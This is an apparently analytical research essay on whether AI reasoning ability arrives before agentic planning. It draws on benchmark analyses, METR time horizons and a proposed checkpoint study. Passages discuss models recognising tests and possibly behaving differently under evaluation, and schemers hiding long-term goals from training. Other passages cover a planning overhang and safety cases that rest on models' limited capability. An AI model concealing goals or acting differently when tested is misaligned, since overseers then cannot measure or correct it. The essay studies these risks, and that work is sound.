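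Some kinds of situational awareness appear in models that are too weak to act as general agents. Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters can't reliably follow instructions, but its activations contain information about what it knows. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters distinguishes tests from ordinary use before it has learned to be an assistant. If there is a period in which AIs reason well but plan badly, the AIs people rely on during it may still be aware of their situation. They would be safer because they couldn't do much with that knowledge. But they might still behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make it harder to measure how long the period lasts.

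Scheming requires more than any of these experiments tested. A schemer would have to understand how training could change its goals and use that understanding in a plan, which is closer to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A probe that separates chat messages from benchmark questions reveals almost nothing about whether a model can do this.

The results weaken one of Carlsmith's hopes. He thought that developers could remove long-term goals more easily if these formed before the model became aware of its situation. Olmo 3 has some ability to recognise tests by the end of pretraining and gets better at it during supervised fine-tuning, while the training that rewards long chains of work usually comes later. If long-term goals come from that later training, they will form in models that already have part of the awareness needed to hide them. Wheaton could reply that this is harmless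 if the models have the right goals by then. None of these studies measured goals, so they can't settle who is right. To do that, researchers would have to test the same checkpoints for both awareness and long-term goals, and find a way to detect the goals that doesn't rely on the model revealing them.

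## Whether reasoning and agentic ability separate in released models

Outsiders can compare only the finished versions of the strongest models, usually by their scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard tests. If reasoning and agentic ability are separate, some models should be much better at one than the other. At first sight this seems rare, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest.

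Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank in one category is a good guide to its rank in another. But none of the categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other") is specifically for agentic tasks.

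In its essay on the deep and contingent worlds, Epoch AI used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first sum, or component, captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), 0.27 for Balrog (playing games) and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (repairing software). A model with a high score on this component does well on most of the benchmarks.

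### How release dates raise the correlations

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities can look closely related when the data cover several years. If $n$ models take two tests and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 take a mathematics test and an agentic test, and 6 is the best rank:

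| | Three older models | Three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in mathematics | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Rank as agents | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |

Within each generation, models that are better at math are always worse at agentic tasks, so the correlation is −1. But across all six models the correlation is 0.54, and with five generations of three models each, it would be 0.93. A median correlation of 0.73 is therefore compatible with a trade-off between the two abilities among models of the same age.

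Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

The first component has the same weakness, since the biggest difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2025 is that the later model is better overall. Gaps in the data may add to the effect. Most models lack scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some tests also have similar scores on the others, which is part of what we want to find out.

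### The second component

Once the first component has accounted for general improvement, the second shows what else distinguishes the models. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
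| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Models that score high on this component are better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics, than their general ability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

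This is some evidence that agentic ability and hard reasoning can separate. But Epoch AI describes the component as only borderline significant compared with random data, and two of its seven largest weights are for vision. The low end of the component also includes both GPT-5, which was very good at mathematics, and GPT-4o-mini, which was not.

The component sorts models by company, rather than by release date as we would expect if every developer's models became good reasoners first and good agents later. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably made its models this way on purpose, which would mean that two companies with access to similar methods reached different balances between the same abilities. This favours the view that developers choose the order, although the pattern is weak and the models at both ends of the component date from 2024 and 2025.

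### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's general index to give each model four scores. They also included nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts, to put human and AI abilities on the same scales.

Their method comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Test-taker $i$ has four abilities $\theta_{i1}$ to $\theta_{i4}$. Benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $d_b$ and four positive weights $a_{b1}$ to $a_{b4}$, which represent how much each ability matters for it. It also has a guessing floor $g_b$, which is 0.25 for an exam with four options per question. The expected score is

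$$g_b + \frac{1-g_b}{1+\exp\!\left(d_b-\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{ik}\right)}.$$

The researchers didn't decide in advance what the four abilities were. They fitted the model to the scores, then named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI | Probably above the average person, below experts |
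| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question-answering | Older tests that models have largely mastered | Unknown, because nobody gave these tests to recent models |

This looks a lot like the gap Ngo predicted, with models outperforming committees of experts in science but only matching a skilled generalist on agentic tasks. There are several reasons to be cautious about it.

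The science axis may reward recall more than research ability. On a set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and domain experts scored 43%. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 95%, domain experts 81%, and skilled generalists 22%, which is worse than guessing. A model that has read most of the published literature has a large advantage on such questions. Every model on this axis since 2023 scores above the human baselines, but the models of 2023 were clearly not better scientists than committees of experts. FrontierMath requires much more than recall, but it is only one of the tests that define the axis.

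The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, which is about six scores per test-taker on average. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit these scores equally well, so without further assumptions, different runs of the model found different axes. The runs agreed once two assumptions were added. The first was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, with similar rules for other tiers. The second was that each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the last.

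The ten runs still placed the human tiers differently. In four of them, the tiers were much lower on the agentic axis than in the other six, but almost the same on the science axis. In those four runs, models were close to passing every human tier on agentic work too, so the difference between science and agentic work would largely disappear. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The researchers report the majority version, but its appearing in six of ten runs doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being right.

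The four-axis model predicted held-out scores far better than a one-axis model did, but the data include people as well as AI models, so this doesn't show that reasoning and agentic ability separate in AI models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and specialised science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single axis can't represent both patterns, so extra axes would improve predictions even if AI models' reasoning and agentic abilities always rose together.

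The equation also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Suppose a benchmark gives a weight of 1 to both science and agentic ability, and has a difficulty of 2 and no guessing floor. A test-taker with 2 in each ability would score 88%, as would one with 4 in science and 0 in agentic ability. This is hard to believe for a research project, where knowing more chemistry doesn't make up for forgetting which experiments are finished. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its abilities at once, but they couldn't get it to converge.

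### The Riemann hypothesis

Another way to compare the two abilities is to look at the hardest tasks models can do. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge wrote on his website that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that the proof is correct.

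Alpöge did part of the planning. According to his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in a simpler setting and then steered it towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of how well Claude can reason when an expert helps to choose the direction, but much weaker evidence that it would have chosen that direction alone.

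In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of proofs, including one of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. After it appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, but Alpöge and Claude proved it within weeks.

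Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, which matters for Shulman's argument about long chains of work. If every line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, the proof would contain about 17 errors, and any one of them could invalidate it. Lean catches such errors, so they don't accumulate. Current AIs can therefore contribute to extremely long pieces of work if something reliable checks each step.

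The result was hard for a person to use, though. Alpöge had the AI write a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it unreadable "slop". Deciding which parts of an argument a reader needs is also an intellectual task, but a proof checker can't be used to test how well it was done.

### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers estimate a time horizon. They fit a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the curve has roughly this form:

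$$\Pr(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the chance of success is one half, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

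The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

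Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came only from occasional random slips, it should have succeeded at least sometimes on nearly every task. The model apparently lacked something besides reliability that some of the tasks required.

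Even a very long horizon on these tasks would be incomplete evidence of general planning, because the tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of using automatic scores. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years without regular feedback from a manager.

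METR's November report included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

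Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar" on test design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this area to remain hard to establish. If expert judgement is the only way to score the work, each data point takes a lot of expert time, and experts may disagree about it.

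### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November on how often the company's agents completed tasks that its researchers wanted done. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests that they had an even chance of success at a task length of around two to four hours or less, far below the 27 hours that public models reached on METR's tasks.

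OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, gives more detail on how the agents worked. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on, made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

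The small share of planning shows that even OpenAI's researchers, who have access to very strong models and good reason to save time, use agents mainly to carry out plans. It doesn't show that the agents are bad at planning. Deciding which experiment to run may take a paragraph, while the code for it takes thousands of lines. Researchers may also prefer to make the interesting decisions themselves, or may not yet trust agents with them.

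Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the task length implied by benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. But he derived the benchmark figures from Epoch AI's general index, so they are not direct measurements of time horizons. Some tasks employees assign may also be impossible or depend on knowledge the agent never received, whereas METR chooses tasks that are fair to both people and AIs.

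There may also be a bias in the other direction, with the success rate rising more slowly than the agents' ability. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, probably leave out many they expect the agents to fail, and will assign harder work as agents improve. The figures are therefore better evidence of how useful agents are to OpenAI than of how good they are at a fixed set of tasks.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Monitoring a run sounds more like managing a project than coding does, and developers have trained models most heavily for coding. If planning were the agents' main obstacle, we might expect them to do better at coding. The comparison is rough, because most of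 the monitoring may be routine and the coding tasks may be exceptionally difficult.

### Unfamiliar games and formal planning

General planning has to work in unfamiliar situations, and METR's tasks and OpenAI's research tasks only partly test this ability. ARC-AGI-3 tests it more directly by requiring a model to explore small games and work out their rules and goals without instructions.

Results on this test depend on how researchers set it up. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored higher and worked more efficiently on ARC-AGI-3 with two settings, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses older material so that the model can continue working. A person who kept forgetting their own conclusions while exploring a game would do badly too. Ngo's imaginary scientist, who forgot what it was doing after a month, might likewise need better software around the model more than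 training in long-term memory.

Formal planning problems are easier to score but less like the real world. In a typical example, an AI has to deliver packages to several cities with a limited number of trucks. It receives a complete description of the starting position, the goal, and what every possible action does, then returns a list of actions for a program to check. Under the definitions used here, this is domain reasoning about plans, because the AI doesn't have to discover what its actions do or choose a new goal, and the description covers everything that can happen.

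A high score on such problems would therefore be weak evidence of general planning, particularly if the AI had practised on similar ones, which developers can generate and mark by computer in any quantity. Persistent failure would be stronger evidence against it, because an AI that can't keep track of trucks in a fully described world will probably have trouble with real suppliers.

### Checkable work and other work

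The results from 2026 separate more clearly by whether something can check the work quickly than by whether it involves reasoning or planning:

| | Few actions | Many actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, reliable check | Competition mathematics | Software tasks that take people a day |
| No quick, reliable check | Scoring philosophical arguments | Running a shop |

Models do well on both examples in the first row and worse on both in the second. They score arguments less well than people do, although the task requires reasoning and little or no agentic work. They have become very good at long software tasks, which require many actions. Epoch AI similarly warned that the recent acceleration in mathematics and programming might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

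We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning is responsible for most of the recent progress, since it needs a way to score each attempt. The pattern also reveals a problem with comparing domain reasoning and general planning, because domain reasoning is defined partly by having checkable answers, while general planning includes many tasks that nobody can score quickly. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the feedback available in training, and would shrink if developers found a good way to score judgement.

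Ease of checking can't explain all the results. Programmers can usually test the code that runs finished models, but OpenAI's agents failed at most tasks involving that code. The table also has only one example in each cell, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

These results don't settle the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for the Riemann proof. The slower progress on judgement is slightly more informative. Ngo expected slower progress on tasks with slow feedback, but Yudkowsky could reply that it also shows that a system that isn't a good planner can do little of the work that matters most.

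Companies now train their best reasoning models to write software and use websites as well as prove theorems, and sell them as agents. We therefore can't tell whether agentic training helps these models solve hard problems, or whether they fail at long projects because they lack planning ability or only because they lack suitable practice. We could learn much more from a model with the same mathematical ability but no agentic training, but companies have little commercial reason to build one.

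## How the gap could be measured, and how wide it might be

Even with such a model, researchers would have to agree on what counts as a gap. Suppose they choose a threshold $c_R$ for domain reasoning and a threshold $c_P$ for general planning. If the emergence times are $T_R(c_R)$ and $T_P(c_P)$, the gap is

$$G = T_P(c_P) - T_R(c_R).$$

A positive gap means that reasoning came first. Depending on the comparison, its unit is tokens, parameters or months.

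Both emergence times should come from one lineage, such as the checkpoints of a single training run or successive releases in one family. If the reasoning date came from OpenAI's models and the planning date from Anthropic's, the gap would partly measure how the two companies differ. Both scores should also come after elicitation, because a model that can't run a shop for lack of a browser may still be able to plan.

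### Thresholds that reverse the order

These invented scores show how much depends on the thresholds:

| Training text | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens | 30 | 5 |
| 2 trillion | 50 | 20 |
| 4 trillion | 60 | 55 |
| 8 trillion | 65 | 80 |

With a threshold of 50 for both abilities, reasoning emerges at 2 trillion tokens and planning at 4 trillion, a gap of 2 trillion. With a threshold of 60, the gap grows to 4 trillion. With a threshold of 70, planning emerges at 8 trillion tokens and reasoning never does. If both scores rise steadily between checkpoints, the curves cross at about 61. Two researchers studying the same model could therefore report opposite orders, even with many checkpoints, if one chose a threshold of 60 and the other chose 65.

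Neither of them would have made a mistake, so the thresholds need some justification from outside the tests. For the safety arguments, the reasoning threshold that matters is the level at which a system can do research that helps people control later systems, and the planning threshold is the level at which a system could carry out a long plan against people's wishes. These levels may be different scores on the two tests.

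Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. For example, if time horizons measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

This objection applies less to emergence times than to most measures of progress. If someone stretches a test's scale, the threshold moves with it, and the same checkpoint is still the first to pass. But the objection does count against treating a 60 on one test as equal to a 60 on another, and against extending a line through past scores to predict when a model will pass the next threshold.

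### From a ratio to a number of months

For released models, a rough estimate of the gap in calendar time needs only two numbers. Let $h$ be the best models' time horizon on reasoning tasks today, and suppose their horizon on agentic tasks is $k$ times shorter. If both horizons double every $d$ months, the agentic horizon will reach $h$ after $L$ months, where

$$\frac{h}{k}\cdot 2^{L/d} = h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = d\,\log_2 k.$$

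The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to multiply the horizon by $k$. A factor of 100 takes about 6.6 doublings. That is about 24 months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, 3.6 months per doubling, and about 47 months at the rate in METR's original time-horizon paper, 7 months per doubling.

The best-known source for $k$ is METR's 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* Its researchers ran no new experiments. For most of the benchmarks, they inferred horizons from published scores and estimates of how long each task takes people. Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, where a model operates a computer or a website. METR put computer use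 about two years behind the rest. The formula gives a similar lag of 23 months for a factor of 50 at four months per doubling.

But METR's software tasks are agentic too, and they were in the same group as the mathematics contests. If success on long software tasks counts as planning, $k$ was close to 1 in 2025 and there was hardly any gap. The two-year figure applies only if operating a computer is a better test of planning than writing software, which is doubtful.

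A more recent ratio would be useful. In January 2026 METR repeated the range of 40 to 100 and gave poor perception as one of the causes. Public models have a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks, while in October 2026 OpenAI's agents had a roughly even chance of completing two-to-four-hour research tasks. Dividing the first horizon by the second gives another estimate, with $k$ between about 7 and 14.

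| Comparison | $k$ | Lag if $d$ = 3.6 months | Lag if $d$ = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests and METR's software tasks, 2025 | About 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| METR's tasks and OpenAI's own research tasks, 2026 | 7–14 | 10–14 months | 19–26 months |
| Mathematics or software and operating a computer, 2025 | 40–100 | 19–24 months | 37–47 months |

The middle row comes closest to what the safety arguments need, because one side of the comparison uses tasks that a company really wanted done. But it still compares different models and two kinds of agentic work. It measures how far agents' success on clear, self-contained tasks is ahead of their success on ordinary ones. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which compare benchmarks with real work in a different way, would give 18 or 19 months.

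The table can't include the most impressive reasoning. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 167 years since Bernhard Riemann proposed it, so the proof has no human completion time and therefore no horizon to compare. If models' horizon in mathematics is now far beyond 27 hours, the first row is out of date and the gap between mathematics and software has widened since 2025.

Errors in $k$ have a limited effect on the lag, because doubling $k$ adds only one doubling time. But individual horizons are very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, and at 3.6 months per doubling, an 11-fold increase takes about a year.

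### If the two abilities grow at different rates

The formula assumes that both horizons double equally fast. Suppose instead that the reasoning horizon doubles every $d_R$ months and the planning horizon every $d_P$ months. If $H$ is the horizon that researchers choose as the threshold for both, the gap is

$$G(H) = d_P\log_2 k + (d_P-d_R)\log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

When the rates are equal, the second term is zero and the gap is the same at every threshold. Otherwise the gap changes as the tasks get harder. If $k = 100$, the reasoning horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the planning horizon doubles every 7, the gap is about 47 months at today's reasoning horizon and grows by 3.4 months each time the threshold doubles. If the planning horizon doubles every 3 months instead, the gap is about 20 months and shrinks slowly as the threshold rises.

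METR found that computer use was improving about as fast as mathematics and software, which supports the simple version. But rates varied widely in other areas. The horizon on practice versions of the AIME mathematics competition doubled about every three months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. If planning improved only as fast as self-driving has, its horizon would take about 11 years to grow by a factor of 100. METR had very little data on abilities with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such abilities usually catch up or stagnate.

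The rate may not stay constant either. In an assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models have lately improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI research done by AIs probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs speed up the development of better AIs).

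The 3.6-month doubling time is recent, so it probably already includes some of this acceleration, and halving it would count the same effect twice. But the acceleration could continue. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a lag of 24 months would fall to about 18. Forecasts can be very sensitive to this kind of assumption. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

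The four-axis model of AI and human abilities implies a longer lag. Models passed a skilled generalist's level in science by 2023 but had only just reached it as agents by September 2026, a gap of around three years. At the level of a committee of experts, the gap is at least that long and hasn't closed yet. This estimate is less reliable than the ratio from METR's and OpenAI's tasks, because models can score well on the science axis through recall, which makes strong reasoning appear to have arrived earlier than it did.

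### How cheaply a reasoner becomes an agent

All these estimates describe how quickly companies have closed such gaps. The fastest they could close one depends on the cost of turning a good reasoner into an agent.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, offer a useful way to define that cost. They call the best average score a model can reach, with permitted kinds of training and a fixed budget, its *reachability*. If $m$ is the model, $B$ the budget, $A$ a training method and $J$ the score on a task, then

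$$\text{Reach}_B(m) = \sup_{A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(A_B(m))\big].$$

The budget needed to add agency is then the smallest one at which a model's reachability on planning tasks passes the planning threshold. Two models with the same planning score today could need very different budgets.

Mao and colleagues found this with arithmetic. They took checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on invented word problems. Two of the checkpoints started at 3.5% accuracy. After the same training, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

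Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, training the model with rewards for correct answers raised its arithmetic accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. At the end of pretraining, the same training raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5% to 82%. If 50% accuracy counts as emergence, arithmetic hasn't emerged by the end of pretraining when researchers test the model as it is, but it has when they first give the model 500 steps of this training.

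Mao and colleagues also gave rewards at random, so that they carried no information about which answers were right, to test whether such training teaches arithmetic or brings out an existing ability. This barely helped at the end of pretraining. But after another 5 billion tokens, at the start of mid-training, it raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average. The model must have been using something it had already learned, together with clues in the prompt. At a later checkpoint, random rewards worked in some runs even when the questions were meaningless strings of tokens, as long as the instruction to solve a math problem remained.

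Random rewards are an unreliable test, though. Half the runs at that first mid-training checkpoint produced nearly all the improvement, and the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 mid-training checkpoints. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, which the random rewards were meant to exclude. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the best results.

The timing also differed between tasks. After 462 billion tokens, training with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions that require looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. A model that needs little extra training to become good at one skill may need much more for another. Mao and colleagues tested only arithmetic, lookup and short programs, so their results can't tell us how much training planning would take. But they show that a low score on an agentic test is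 poor evidence that a model would need a lot more training to become an agent.

Some of what agents lack may be easy to add. According to METR, OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. At a model's horizon, half of its attempts fail. If better clicking turned three quarters of those failures into successes, only one attempt in eight would fail. METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so tasks would then have to be about 9.5 times longer before half the attempts failed again. A $k$ of 100 would fall to about 10, and the lag would fall from 24 months to about 12.

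That estimate is generous, because a model that clicks in the right place may still fail for another reason. Models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying text. Still, the estimate suggests that a large part of the two-year lag in computer use may have had nothing to do with planning. The two-minute horizon that METR gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world may also be short largely for reasons other than planning.

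Poor judgement looks harder to fix. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 already had tools and a lot of practice with software, so giving it a browser and a bank account would not have fixed these problems.

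### The planning overhang

A long gap could also end suddenly. Developers built language models that could forecast and write plans before the models could do much on their own. People who worried about AI had once expected the first goal-seeking agents to have little influence and a poor understanding of the world, and those agents' failures would have given people time to learn.

The *planning overhang* argument is that these models accumulate ability that later agents can use, just as spare computing power would let a new program run at huge scale from its first day. An agent with a goal could use one model to predict what was likely to happen and another to work out what to do about it. The lag formula assumes that the agentic horizon closes a 100-fold gap through 6.6 successive doublings. With an overhang, adding one missing component might close most of that gap at once.

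The argument also implies that better planning tools help agents more than they help people, at least until the tools reach human level. Raising a tool from slightly below human level to human level does little for people, who can already plan that well, but a lot for an agent that can't. Improvements beyond human level help both. The claim that people gain little from human-level tools seems overstated, because they also benefit from having a thousand cheap planners of ordinary ability.

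People might conclude that developers should build agents sooner and delay better planning tools, so that the first agents are weak. This would give earlier warnings, but it would give up much of the period in which Carlsmith hoped safer systems could help. The case for it is weaker now that companies sell agents anyway and Andon Labs' shops produce harmless failures.

Those shops are also evidence against the simplest form of the overhang. The models that ran them were among the best reasoners available, so each agent could supply its own excellent advice, yet all of them lost money. An agent has to notice which facts matter before it can ask for good advice about them, and Mythos 5 had trouble doing that. But if this kind of judgement is the missing component, the overhang could be large.

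### A study of open checkpoints

Researchers could measure the gap directly in an open model. Olmo 3 is the obvious choice, because it has public checkpoints from every stage of training. A study might go like this:

1. Choose about 20 checkpoints, with extra ones around the points where the developers changed the training data.
2. Write new reasoning problems in mathematics and programming, and new planning problems set in simulated worlds, such as a shop or an expedition. The model has to discover how each world works, and something goes wrong partway through.
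3. Keep the worlds entirely in text, so that clicking and vision don't matter, and match the two sets of problems for the number of steps and the length of the answers.
4. Test every checkpoint as it is, then again after the same small amount of training on each ability. Use different worlds for training and testing.
5. Report the gap for a whole range of thresholds, with human scores marked on each test.

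One control would be to give the model a good plan and ask it only to carry the plan out. If it still fails, the obstacle is execution rather than planning. Another would be to train some copies of the model only on mathematics and see whether they improve in the simulated worlds.

The three views predict different results. If Ngo is right, reasoning should reach useful levels before planning does, and model copies trained on mathematics should remain poor planners for some time. If Yudkowsky is right, models should fail at the hardest reasoning problems until their planning improves, and training on either skill should improve the other. If the order depends on what developers choose to train first, the gap should reverse when the training order is reversed.

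The amount of computation looks manageable. Mao and colleagues illustrated their results with four runs per checkpoint using correct rewards and eight using random ones. Doing the same for 20 checkpoints and two abilities would take 480 short runs per model size. Simulated projects take much longer to run than arithmetic problems, so a first study might leave out the random-reward runs, leaving 160.

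Contaminated tests could distort the measured gap in either direction. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on, have public solutions that models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of these tasks are in METR's selection. Memorised answers to agentic tasks would make planning seem to appear too early and the gap look too small, while memorised answers to mathematics problems would make the gap look too big. Using new problems avoids most of this distortion, though a model might still have seen similar ones.

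Poor elicitation is more likely to exaggerate the gap. A model can fail an agentic test because it doesn't know the format for calling a tool, forgets an instruction or runs out of room for its notes, whereas a mathematics problem needs little more than a prompt. Base models are also bad at following instructions, so planning might seem to emerge during supervised fine-tuning when the model has only learned what people are asking for. Giving both abilities the same amount of training would help, though the training may be more effective for one than the other.

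Evaluation awareness is the hardest problem to remove. Small open models probably can't use it to hide their abilities, so it matters more for the strongest models than for Olmo 3. But Olmo 3 is too weak to find new algorithms or run a company. The study could show whether ordinary reasoning and planning appear in a fixed order, but people would still have to guess whether that order holds at the capability level where the safety arguments apply.

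### Safety that depends on limited ability

Some safety judgements already rely on models being unable to do certain things. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) All three reviewers work at METR, and Barnes is the same Beth Barnes who objected to Ngo's comparison with chimpanzees.

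Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess, published in October, was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

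In May, METR (2026) had reasoned similarly about a different risk when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

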